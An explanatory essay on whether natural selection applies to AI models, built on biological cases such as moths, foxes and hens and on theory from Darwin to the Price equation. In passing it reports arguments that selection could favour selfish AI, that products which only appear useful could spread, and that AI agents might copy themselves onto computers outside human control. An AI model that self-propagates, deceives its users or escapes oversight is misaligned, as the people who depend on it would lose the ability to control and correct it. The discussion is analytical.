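# Does evolutionary theory apply to AI? Natural selection, human design and machine learning

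## What it means for evolutionary theory to apply to artificial systems

Biologists use evolutionary theory to explain how populations of living things change over generations. Its central idea is natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The idea does not depend on genes or cells, and people have long tried to apply it to languages, technologies, firms and computer programs. The newest candidate is artificial intelligence (AI), particularly models that learn from data to write text, produce code or recognise images. These models differ, many of them descend from earlier models, and some spread far more widely than others, but people also engineer them. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the theory is still useful in such a case, and part of their disagreement is about what "apply" means.

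### Natural selection in one example

In *Digital Genesis*, a short history of evolution on computers, Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) explain that when individuals differ in a characteristic they pass on, a variety that helps its carriers reproduce becomes more common over time. These differences are called variation. Heredity is the tendency of descendants to resemble their ancestors. Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves descendants or copies, so it measures spread, not quality.

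The peppered moth is the textbook case of natural selection. It has a pale, speckled form and a dark form, and a single gene determines the difference, so colour is inherited in a simple way. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark where the moths rest by day. After 1970, as the bark grew cleaner, they became rare again. Biologists had long attributed this decline to birds, which find dark moths more easily on clean bark. By the 1990s many had doubts, because earlier experimenters had, for instance, pinned dead moths to tree trunks or released far more moths than a wood would normally hold.

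The British biologist Michael Majerus answered with a six-year experiment in his garden near Cambridge. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed the results after his death. Each night Majerus put one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn and checked four hours after sunrise which moths had gone. He presumed that predators had eaten the missing moths, and in about a quarter of cases he had seen a bird do it. Of the 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21%) disappeared, compared with 100 of the 342 dark moths (29%). After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth was 91% as likely as a pale moth to survive the day, with a margin of error from 84% to 97%. Moths live for several days, so this disadvantage accumulates. The dark share of the catch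 in local traps fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

The birds were hunting for food, with no aim of changing the moth population. This is blind selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. When people choose, as pigeon breeders do, biologists call it artificial selection. Natural selection in the broad sense covers both blind and artificial selection. The variation among the moths was also blind. Biologists call mutations random because a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful.

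### How an AI model comes about and changes

An AI model of the current kind consists mostly of numbers, its weights, often billions of them, together with code that fixes how the weights turn an input into an output. The weights usually start out random. Developers then train the model. A program feeds it examples and computes a "loss", a number that grows with the distance between the model's output and the desired one. It works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and changes all the weights a little in that direction. In symbols, with *w* for the weights and *L* for the loss:

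*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η*∇*L*(*w*(old))

Here the gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* is the step size, which the developers set. Gradient descent repeats this step a very large number of times. It changes a single set of weights, much as learning changes a single animal, so it doesn't need a population in which some sets are eliminated. Differences between models come mainly from outside this process, because developers choose different designs, data and settings, and the random starting values differ.

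A finished model is usually the starting point for others. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, producing a new model whose weights descend from the old ones. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment, reports that developers increasingly look for gains in this later refinement. An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small trained set beside them. Quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student inherits behaviour from the teacher but need not share its weights or design.

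*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these lines of descent through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use. One family begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. Eighteen models derive directly from the IBM original, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, and one has many more than the other. The family shows variation, descent and unequal numbers of offspring, though its tree includes only the parentage that developers documented. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction, except that a merged model can have more than two parents. They also warn that nothing in a model, whether weights, code or documentation, is a perfect analogy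 for DNA.

Before release, developers test candidate versions and drop some of them. They can release a model by publishing its weights, or by selling access while keeping the weights on their own machines. Operators then run as many identical copies as demand requires. When they retire a model, they stop running it, although stored or published copies may remain. The table marks the steps at which something varies, is passed on or is selected.

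| Step | What varies | What passes on | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Design, data, settings, starting weights | Code, data and methods from earlier projects | Developers, who abandon weak runs |
| Fine-tuning and adapters | New training data and aims | Most of what the parent's weights encode | Developers, who choose a parent to build on |
| Merging | The parents and the proportions of the mix | Weights from several parents | Developers, who keep the mixes that work |
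| Distillation | The student's size and design | The teacher's behaviour | Developers, who choose a teacher |
| Testing | Nothing new | Whatever each candidate already carries | Test scores, and the people who act on them |
| Release and use | Instructions and tools that users add | Exact copies of the weights | Customers, operators, imitators |
| Retirement | Nothing new | Outputs and data that successors reuse | Operators and their budgets |

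It is obvious what to count in moths, but not in AI. Weights are the nearest thing to a genome in that computers copy them exactly, but a model trained from scratch inherits none. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, argues that heredity continues anyway because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. On that view, AI systems inherit designs, code and data. Text that one model wrote can also end up in the training data of a model at another company, so data has its own lineage.

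Companies are also candidates. They vary, keep their habits, and prosper or fail, but they mostly grow instead of reproducing. It is unsettled whether that matters. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on evolution and AI, Boudry and Friederich treat growth without clear reproduction, such as that of empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that populations can evolve by selection even when their members leave no offspring. What counts as success also depends on the choice of unit. If a company retires a model and replaces it with one trained from scratch on the same design, a lineage of weights ends, but the design gains a descendant and the company may well grow.

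### The objection from design

The obvious objection is that nature is supposed to control selection in evolution, whereas people design AI. Nobody designed the dark moth or chose which moths would survive, but engineers plan their models and decide which ones to keep. Boudry and Friederich report that optimists about AI have drawn comfort from this contrast, because if machines are not products of natural selection, there is no reason to expect them to have the human appetite for dominance.

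That objection contains two claims. The first is that variation is directed, meaning that new variants arise with some tendency towards improvement. An engineer alters a design because she has reason to think the change will help, and gradient descent is designed to move the weights towards lower loss. The second is that the results of this learning pass to descendants, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, stresses both differences in its announcement of a paper on "evolvable AI", saying that such systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI development as a directed walk through a tree of possible programs, where earlier models of evolution used a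 random walk.

The other claim is that people do the selecting, by deciding which models get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* also accepts this, at least for the early stages.

Directed variation and selection by people can each occur without the other. If a programmer makes random changes to a program and keeps whichever version runs fastest, a person is selecting among undirected variants. If AI agents rewrite their own code with some skill and copy themselves onto any computer they can reach, the variation is directed but no person selects. Boudry and Friederich point out that both cases satisfy the Lewontin conditions, the usual test for natural selection, which requires variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The test doesn't specify where variants come from or who picks among them, so AI would still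 fall under natural selection in the broad sense even if all variation were directed or people did all the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think guided selection matters more than directed variation, because an intelligent selector changes which traits spread even when the variants are random.

But people can control selection and still get traits they did not choose. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and a test of behaviour can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Hendrycks similarly argues that a product that only appears useful to its users may spread as well as one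 that is useful. These are arguments from principle, and how much they matter for any given model has to be measured.

### Three senses of "applies"

In its weakest sense, "evolutionary theory applies to AI" means that the theory's equations describe how AI systems change. The Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring, can describe almost anything with ancestors and descendants. Suppose a company runs ten models, of which five score 40 on some test and five score 80, so the average is 60. The company could raise the average to 80 by replacing the weaker five with copies of the stronger. It could also reach 80 by fine-tuning all ten, with each model producing one successor that scores 20 points higher. The equation describes both cases equally well, but the entire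 rise is due to selection in the first and to differences between parents and offspring in the second.

On a stronger reading, evolutionary theory applies to a system only if selection explains the resulting traits. The ten fine-tuned models do not meet this standard, because no model left more successors than another. The moths do, but showing this took evidence that no equation could supply. Critics had proposed migration or physiological differences as causes of the dark moths' decline. Majerus measured how much worse dark moths survived, and the difference was large enough to account for the decline. A comparable case for AI would have to show how much of a trait's spread came from developers and users copying the models that had it more often, and how much came from training that put it into every model.

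The boldest reading is that the theory predicts traits before anyone has seen them. Hendrycks predicts selfishness in this way, meaning behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Predicting a trait takes more than being able to explain it by selection, because one must also know what the environment favours. Someone who knew everything about moth genetics and bird appetites but had never seen the trees could predict that camouflage would win, but not whether the moths would turn dark or pale, since that depended on the soot on the bark. For AI models, the counterpart of the bark is whatever decides which models get copied, such as test results, price, customers' tastes or, if people lost control, perhaps skill at obtaining computers. Boudry and Friederich observe that selection made many breeds of dog meek because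 breeders wanted meekness.

The two claims in the design objection therefore have different consequences. Directed variation weakens explanation by selection, because the more of a trait that designers and training put into a model directly, the less is left for unequal copying to explain. Human selection doesn't weaken that explanation, but it does weaken any prediction based on wild animals, because the traits that spread are the ones people reward, including some they reward by mistake.

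## Selection by human breeders, from 1859

Darwin opened *The Origin of Species* with a chapter on the breeding of pigeons, sheep, dogs and garden plants, and he did not treat human choice as an exception to his theory. His readers already knew that breeders could change animals, and he wanted to persuade them that nature could do the same. He did not explain natural selection in full until the fourth chapter.

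### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin starts with methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite aim. Sir John Sebright, a celebrated pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. Sheep breeders in Saxony placed their merinos on a table and studied them three times, months apart, to choose the very best for breeding. The skill lay in noticing differences so slight that Darwin had tried and failed to see them, and then accumulating them over many generations.

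Unconscious selection involves no plan to change the breed. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs because he wants good ones, but over centuries the breed changes anyway. Darwin's best example is a pair of Leicester sheep flocks. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had each bred purely from the stock of the breeder Bakewell for more than fifty years. Neither wanted a new kind of sheep, yet the two flocks came to look like different varieties.

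In *Natural Selection*, the book's fourth chapter, Darwin asks whether the same principle can work without people. Animals produce more young than can survive, so any individual with a slight advantage has a better chance of living and breeding. He imagines wolves in a season when deer are the main prey and the swiftest wolves survive best. He sees no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people can make greyhounds faster, either by careful selection or by unconscious selection, in which they simply keep their best dogs. Boudry and Friederich interpret unconscious selection as the link between breeding and natural selection in this argument, because it gets readers used to breeds changing in ways nobody planned.

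In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domestication, Darwin explicitly divides selection into methodical, unconscious and natural. He adds that the first two blend into each other, so that only extreme cases are clearly distinct. The power of selection, whether by people or by nature, depends on variability.

Darwin thought that breeders and natural selection would produce different results. Breeders select for their own benefit and judge mostly by outward appearance, whereas natural selection acts on every internal organ and favours whatever helps the animal itself. Breeders also protect weak animals that would die in the wild. But they don't make the variants they choose from. Darwin writes that nobody tried to produce a fantail until he saw a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail, and that the man who first kept such a bird never imagined what its descendants would become.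 AI developers make many of their own variants, so Darwin's argument answers only the part of the design objection about who does the selecting.

### Wallace's warning about domestic animals

Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, thought domestic animals were a bad guide to wild ones. His essay *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* was presented to the Linnean Society of London in July 1858, together with extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings. In it, Wallace argued that naturalists were wrong to assume wild varieties behave like domestic ones. Naturalists of the time took the tendency of domestic varieties to return to the ancestral form when left to themselves as evidence that species were fixed.

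A wild animal needs all its senses and muscles to find food and escape enemies, so even a small improvement helps it. A farm animal receives food and shelter, which makes the same improvement useless and many defects harmless. Wallace argued that short-legged sheep, pouter pigeons and poodles could never have arisen in the wild. If people released such animals, their descendants would either return to something near the wild type or die out. He concluded that nothing about varieties in nature can be inferred from observing domestic animals.

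Wallace overstated his case when he wrote that all variations in a domestic animal have an equal chance of continuing. He left out the breeder's choices, and as Darwin observed, hardly anyone is so careless as to breed from his worst animals. The rest of Wallace's objection is sound and compatible with Darwin's argument, because Darwin was comparing processes and Wallace was comparing the traits they produce. Selection can produce both the wolf and the poodle, but someone who had studied only one would still predict the other's traits poorly.

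### Butler's machines

Four years after the *Origin* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler applied its theory to machines. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the signature "Cellarius". Butler proposed classifying machines into genera and species, tracing the links between them, and looking for useless parts that show descent from an older type, as rudimentary organs do in animals. He regarded the watch as a descendant of bulky thirteenth-century clocks and thought that clocks might one day become extinct.

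He wrote, only in passing, that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In Darwin's terms this is mostly unconscious selection. A buyer picks the better watch to tell the time, without meaning to improve watches, much as the owner of the pointers was thinking of the next shoot.

Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power every day, along with a capacity for self-regulation that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had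 already begun.

Butler wavers on reproduction in the letter. He first says that it will always remain in human hands, then allows that machines may eventually acquire reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. His forecast of human subordination rests instead on the growing number of people who spend their lives tending machines. But selection for usefulness explains only why machines become more useful. To conclude that they would become supreme, Butler also needed the premise that people would come to depend on them too heavily to give them up, which he asserted without argument. He returned to these ideas in his novel *Erewhon*, as The Press noted in a 1935 article looking back at the letter.

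### The breeder's equation

Darwin could not calculate how far a flock would change in one generation. Twentieth-century geneticists could, with what they call the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average for the whole population they came from. The response, *R*, is the average for their offspring minus that same population average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up and pass reliably from parent to offspring. It lies between 0 and 1, and the exponent is only part of the symbol.

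Suppose the sheep in a flock weigh 60 kg on average and the breeder keeps only parents that average 70 kg. The selection differential is 10 kg. If the heritability of weight is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 10 = 3 kg, so the next generation should average 63 kg under the same conditions. The other 7 kg disappear because the chosen parents were heavy partly for reasons they could not pass on, such as better grazing. The formula works because heritability is also the slope of the line that relates offspring to the average of their parents. If a pair of parents averages 1 kg above the flock's average, their offspring should average 0.3 kg above it.

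The calculation is the same whether a breeder or nature does the selecting. If a hard winter had killed the lighter sheep because they were light, and left survivors averaging 70 kg, the predicted response would still be 3 kg. The equation is more dependable on a farm than in the wild, because a breeder who chooses sheep by weight knows that weight determined which sheep bred. Wild sheep on good pasture may be heavier and also have more lambs, even though weight itself has no effect on the number of lambs. The parents would then be heavier than average, but their offspring would not inherit the extra weight that came from the pasture.

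The equation *R* = *h*²*S* assumes that heredity is the only link between generations. If the breeder gave every lamb better feed, the average would rise without selection, and the equation has no term for that. It would also leave out the effect of retraining on AI models whose developers retrain every successor.

A small extension covers traits that the breeder ignores. Heritability is a ratio, *V*ₐ/*V*ₚ, in which *V*ₚ is the total variance of the selected trait and *V*ₐ the part due to additive genetic differences. For a second trait, geneticists replace *V*ₐ with the genetic covariance *C*, which measures how far the same genetic differences affect both traits:

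*R*₂ = (*C*/*V*ₚ)*S*

If *C*/*V*ₚ were 0.1 cm of leg length per kilogram of weight, selecting sheep that are 10 kg heavier would lengthen the next generation's legs by 1 cm, even if the breeder ignored leg length. Darwin called this effect "correlation of growth", and in *Natural Selection* he warned that selecting one part could change others in unexpected ways. He also repeated a report that more chicks of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons died in the egg than could get out of it, so fanciers had to help them hatch.

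### Belyaev's foxes

The most famous experiment on unselected traits began in the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic mammals often have floppy ears, patches of white fur and curled tails, traits that biologists call the domestication syndrome. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the work with him and later took it over, sets out his reasoning in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev believed tameness mattered more than any other quality in an animal's adaptation to life with people. Behaviour depends on hormones and brain chemistry, so selection for tameness would change both, which could affect how the rest of the body develops.

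According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, the researchers started by testing about 100 silver foxes a year and breeding from the dozen or so that were slightly calmer than the rest. In 1960 Trut moved a dozen calm foxes to a larger farm and added the calmest 10% of the animals there. The main experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The researchers put a hand into each cage, bred from the foxes that reacted least fearfully, and compared the results with an unselected population.

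Tameness increased quickly under selection. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that the tamest class, the "elite" foxes, made up 2% of the selected line in the sixth generation and about 70% at the time of writing. National Geographic reports that after nine generations some kits had floppier ears and piebald coats, though nobody had selected for either trait. The experiment became the standard proof that selecting for tameness produces the whole domestication syndrome.

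Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, challenged that proof by tracing where the foxes came from. The founders were not wild. They descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had bred for fur since the 1880s, and a fur promoter named Leo Frank had supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms. Lord and colleagues also collected the figures available for each trait:

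| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | When it first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | On the Canadian farms |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | On the Canadian farms |
| Longer breeding season | 16% | No figure | On the Canadian farms |
| Earlier sexual maturity | One month earlier | Baseline | During the experiment |

Floppy ears, probably the best-known detail of the story, are extremely rare in both groups. White patches and curled tails are much more common in the selected foxes, but chance could have caused this, because both populations are small and had passed through at least three bottlenecks, in which a few animals founded a new group. The decisive test would be whether, within the selected line, the tamest foxes are also the most likely to have traits such as white patches. Lord and colleagues found no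 data on this for any of the traits.

Trut disputed the argument, though Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that she admitted under 10% of the fur-farm foxes had not been very fearful. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that the criteria are too strict, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. *The domestication of the larynx* defends Belyaev's reading with a second experiment, in which selecting wild-caught rats for tameness alone also changed their physiology and brain chemistry. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports the critics. It found, in a small sample, that the skulls of wild foxes differ more from those of both farmed groups than the farmed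 groups' skulls differ from each other.

Much of this dispute is about whether the traits were new, which matters less than it seems because a trait can exist in a population for decades and still spread as a by-product once selection begins. The twelvefold difference in white patches might be such a by-product, though the evidence can't rule out luck. Either way, the breeders fully controlled which foxes bred and selected only for calm behaviour, yet they ended up with more piebald foxes than they would otherwise have had.

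### Muir's hens

William Muir, an American poultry geneticist, worked on aggression in laying hens. Hens that share a cage compete for food and peck one another, sometimes to death, and many farmers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the individual hens that lay the most eggs, the obvious way to get better layers, can reward aggression along with laying, because a hen in a shared cage can outlay her neighbours partly by taking their food or injuring them.

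Muir reported an alternative in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected the whole family as breeding stock according to how the group had done. Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% to 8.8% within a few generations, about the level among unselected hens caged alone, where no neighbour could hurt them. Over the same period, yearly egg production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, largely because the hens lived longer.

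Better conditions in the later years may have caused part of this steep fall. The unselected hens lived alone, so comparing them with the hens in shared cages could not settle how large that part was. To address this, Muir and his colleague James Craig ran later trials with different strains in the same kind of shared cage. Their group-selected hens pecked each other less and died less often than the unselected line. They also did better than a commercial strain whose breeders had selected for individual performance.

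The method worked partly because Muir housed relatives together. When a gentle hen spared her neighbours, she helped half-sisters who were likely to carry the same genes, and so raised the family's chance of breeding. The commercial breeders had controlled reproduction just as completely as Muir did, and none of them wanted hens that killed each other. But they recorded only how many eggs each hen laid, not how many her neighbours failed to lay because of her.

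## Natural selection stated without biology, 1960 to 1983

The breeder's equation works for sheep because genes carry traits from parents to offspring in a way that geneticists understand. Between 1960 and 1983, several scientists and philosophers restated natural selection without reference to genes, and some without reference to living things. On their accounts, computer programs could evolve on the same terms as animals. The accounts differ, however, and the earliest includes a condition on new variants that engineers seem to violate.

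### Campbell and blind variation

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wanted to explain how people reach ideas that nobody has had before. In a 1960 article he argued that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", in which a person tries out many combinations of ideas and keeps the ones that pass some test. William James had compared social change with Darwin's theory in 1880, but in his account society selects individual geniuses, whereas in Campbell's a person selects individual ideas. Campbell's scheme needs a source of variants, a consistent standard for choosing among them and a way to preserve the chosen ones. One person can both produce the variants and select among them, all in an afternoon.

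Researchers argued for decades over the word "blind". It means that the thinker produces variants without knowing which will work, not that all variants are equally likely. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute lasted so long because neither side had defined its terms. He describes each idea by its probability of coming up, its usefulness, and what the thinker already knew about its usefulness. On this approach, an idea can come to mind easily and turn out well, yet still be a lucky guess. Blindness is also a matter of degree, and a chemist with an unfamiliar compound may have much more of it than a plumber facing a familiar leak.

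Campbell acknowledged that people often act with foresight, but he argued that foresight is itself the product of earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short essay that follows him, explains that people with a practical problem usually have expectations about what will work, which they acquired from past successes and failures. On this view, all knowledge goes back to earlier blind trials.

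That may be a good account of where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't make the current variation blind. If an engineer's training lets her propose mostly changes that help, the variation she produces is directed, even if people in her profession first gained that knowledge through blind variation.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Richard Lewontin (1970), a geneticist at the University of Chicago, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ from one another. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as these principles hold. He did not specify how the variation arises.

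Lewontin stressed how general his principles of natural selection are. Offspring could resemble their parents because of genes or culture. The reason some variants leave more descendants also doesn't matter, and they need not compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

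One of Lewontin's examples contains no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The experimenters chose what went into the mixture, but they didn't have to pick out the resistant molecules one by one. The case falls somewhere between natural and artificial selection, and Lewontin's principles apply either way.

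Lewontin was more sceptical about selection among larger units such as populations and species. He observed that biologists had plenty of theory about it but almost no direct evidence from experiments or nature, and he found it remarkable that so many accepted the idea anyway. His principles show where selection could happen, but researchers still have to find out whether it does.

He later changed the third principle. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average even if everyone in it has the same number of offspring, so fitness need not be heritable as long as the trait is. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes the later version, which is the usual form of the Lewontin conditions: variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring. Hendrycks bases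 his argument about AI on almost the same list, with Campbell's word "retention" in place of heredity.

A few writers add that the variation must be random. Lewontin himself did so in 1999, in an article about culture written with Joseph Fracchia. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, leaves the requirement out. He argues that selection can act on variants that already tend to be improvements, although it may then explain less of the outcome. He also doesn't think the line between natural and artificial selection matters to biological theory, because preference and choice play a large part in many natural cases. For example, a peahen's choice of mate affects which variants reproduce.

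### Replicators and interactors

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British zoologist Richard Dawkins called anything that leaves copies of itself a replicator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on replication, he thought a replicator needs longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. Longevity here means that the information lasts, since no physical gene lasts very long. Genes have all three properties, but the body of an animal that reproduces sexually does not, because each generation breaks up its combination of genes and changes to the body during life do not reach the genes it passes on. Dawkins called bodies "vehicles" for the replicators inside them.

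In the book's chapter on culture, Dawkins wrote that Darwinism was too big a theory to be confined to the gene. If he had to bet on one principle of biology that would hold on other planets, he would choose the survival of some replicating entities at the expense of others. He developed the idea in "Universal Darwinism", a paper for a 1982 Cambridge conference that was published the next year in *Evolution from molecules to men*, edited by Bendall. He argued that wherever life has complex adaptations, Darwinian selection will turn out to have produced them. This claim is about the origin of complex adaptation, so it is narrower than the claim that everything that changes evolves. In a 2008 newspaper article, partly reproduced in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), Dawkins objected to people who drag "some garbled version of natural selection" into every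 subject. He allowed that the fittest firms or scientific theories might survive, but urged caution even there.

The American philosopher David Hull thought that "vehicle" obscured an important distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he noticed that Dawkins's replicators do two jobs. They produce copies, and through their effects on the world they influence how well those copies survive. In 1980 Hull introduced the word "interactor" for whatever does the second job. An interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. A bird eats an entire moth, so the moth is the interactor and the gene for its colour is the replicator. Hull treated the lineage, which is the thing that evolves, as a third kind of entity.

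The same thing can be both a replicator and an interactor. Some stretches of DNA, for example, spread because they get themselves copied more often, without helping the animal that carries them. Selection among one kind of interactor can also oppose selection among another. Lewontin had described a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster than its normal counterpart inside a cell, so selection among particles favours it, but selection among fungi works against it because a fungus that contains only the mutant dies.

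An AI model's weights are the closest thing it has to a replicator. The interactor is the running product, which may include instructions and tools as well as the weights. If clumsy instructions drive users away, the operator may run fewer copies of the product, and the weights then spread less even though nothing was wrong with them.

Hull wanted his terms to cover more than genes and bodies, and his best additional case was the immune system. The genes that build certain defensive cells mutate at very high rates. When one of these cells recognises an invader, it multiplies, and later cells tend to bind to the target more strongly. The process takes place inside one animal, and its products die with that animal. In *A general account of selection* (2001), Hull and two colleagues tried to cover genes, immunity and learning from rewards with one definition of selection, in which rounds of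 copying alternate with rounds of interaction that determine what spreads. They admitted it was hard to make the definition general without making it empty. They later had more trouble with learning and culture than with immunity.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea that selection needs replicators. He argues that offspring need only be more like their parents than like randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. A child inherits from two parents without being a copy of either. Similarly, in distillation, a student model that behaves more like its teacher than like other models has inherited some of the teacher's behavior, even if nobody copied the teacher's weights.

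| Account | What it requires | Where variants come from | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1960 | Variation, a consistent test, retention | Blind trials, now or in the past | Anything, including the thinker |
| Lewontin, 1970 | Variation, heredity, differences in fitness | No condition | No condition |
| Dawkins, 1976 | Replicators that last, multiply and copy accurately | Copying errors, in the case of genes | No condition |
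| Hull, 1980 | Replicators, and interactors whose success affects copying | No condition | The interactor's environment, which can include people |

None of the four excludes human selection. Only Campbell makes blindness part of the definition, and even he allows it to have occurred in the past.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American scientist working in London, published an equation that applies to almost anything with parents and descendants. It takes only a few lines to derive.

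Let *z* be a parent's value for some trait, and let *W* be the number of descendants it leaves. The parent's relative fitness, *w*, is *W* divided by the average number of descendants per parent. A parent with *w* = 2 leaves twice as many descendants as average, and the average of *w* over all parents is always 1. Let *z*′ be the average trait value of a parent's descendants, and let Δ*z* = *z*′ − *z*. "Avg" means the average over all parents, and *z̄* is the average trait value of the population.

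A parent with twice as many descendants counts twice in the next generation's average, which is therefore:

*z̄*(new) = Avg(*w* × *z*′)

Since *z*′ is the same as *z* + Δ*z*, this becomes:

*z̄*(new) = Avg(*w* × *z*) + Avg(*w* × Δ*z*)

Subtracting the old average from both sides gives the change:

Δ*z̄* = [Avg(*w* × *z*) − *z̄*] + Avg(*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Because the average of *w* is 1, the part in square brackets is exactly the covariance of *w* and *z*. The result is the Price equation:

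Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + Avg(*w* × Δ*z*)

The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term, Avg(*w* × Δ*z*), is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

The Price equation can be applied to the sheep that averaged 70 kg in a flock averaging 60 kg. If they all have the same number of lambs, the selection term is 10 kg, which is the breeder's selection differential. Their lambs average only 63 kg, so the transmission term is −7 kg and the total change is 3 kg. The breeder's equation gives the same answer, but only the Price equation can include the effects of better feed, mutation, training or redesign.

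In an invented example, three lines of AI models are equally common. A test scores each line for agreeableness, the tendency to go along with what users say. The lines score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they leave 1, 2 and 3 descendants. The developers think their models are too agreeable, so they lower every descendant's score by 0.15.

| Line | Score, *z* | Descendants, *W* | Relative fitness, *w* | *w* × *z* | Each descendant's score |
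|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.65 |

The average of *w* × *z* is 1.80 ÷ 3 = 0.60. The original average score was 0.50, so the selection term is +0.10. The transmission term is −0.15, because every descendant scores 0.15 less than its parent. Together, the two terms lower the average by 0.05, to 0.45. The six descendants' scores add up to 2.70, which gives the same average, 2.70 ÷ 6 = 0.45.

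The most agreeable line left the most descendants, but the average still fell because redesign reduced agreeableness by more than selection raised it. Someone who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that users were turning away from agreeable models. If the developers stopped correcting their models and nothing else changed, the average would start to rise.

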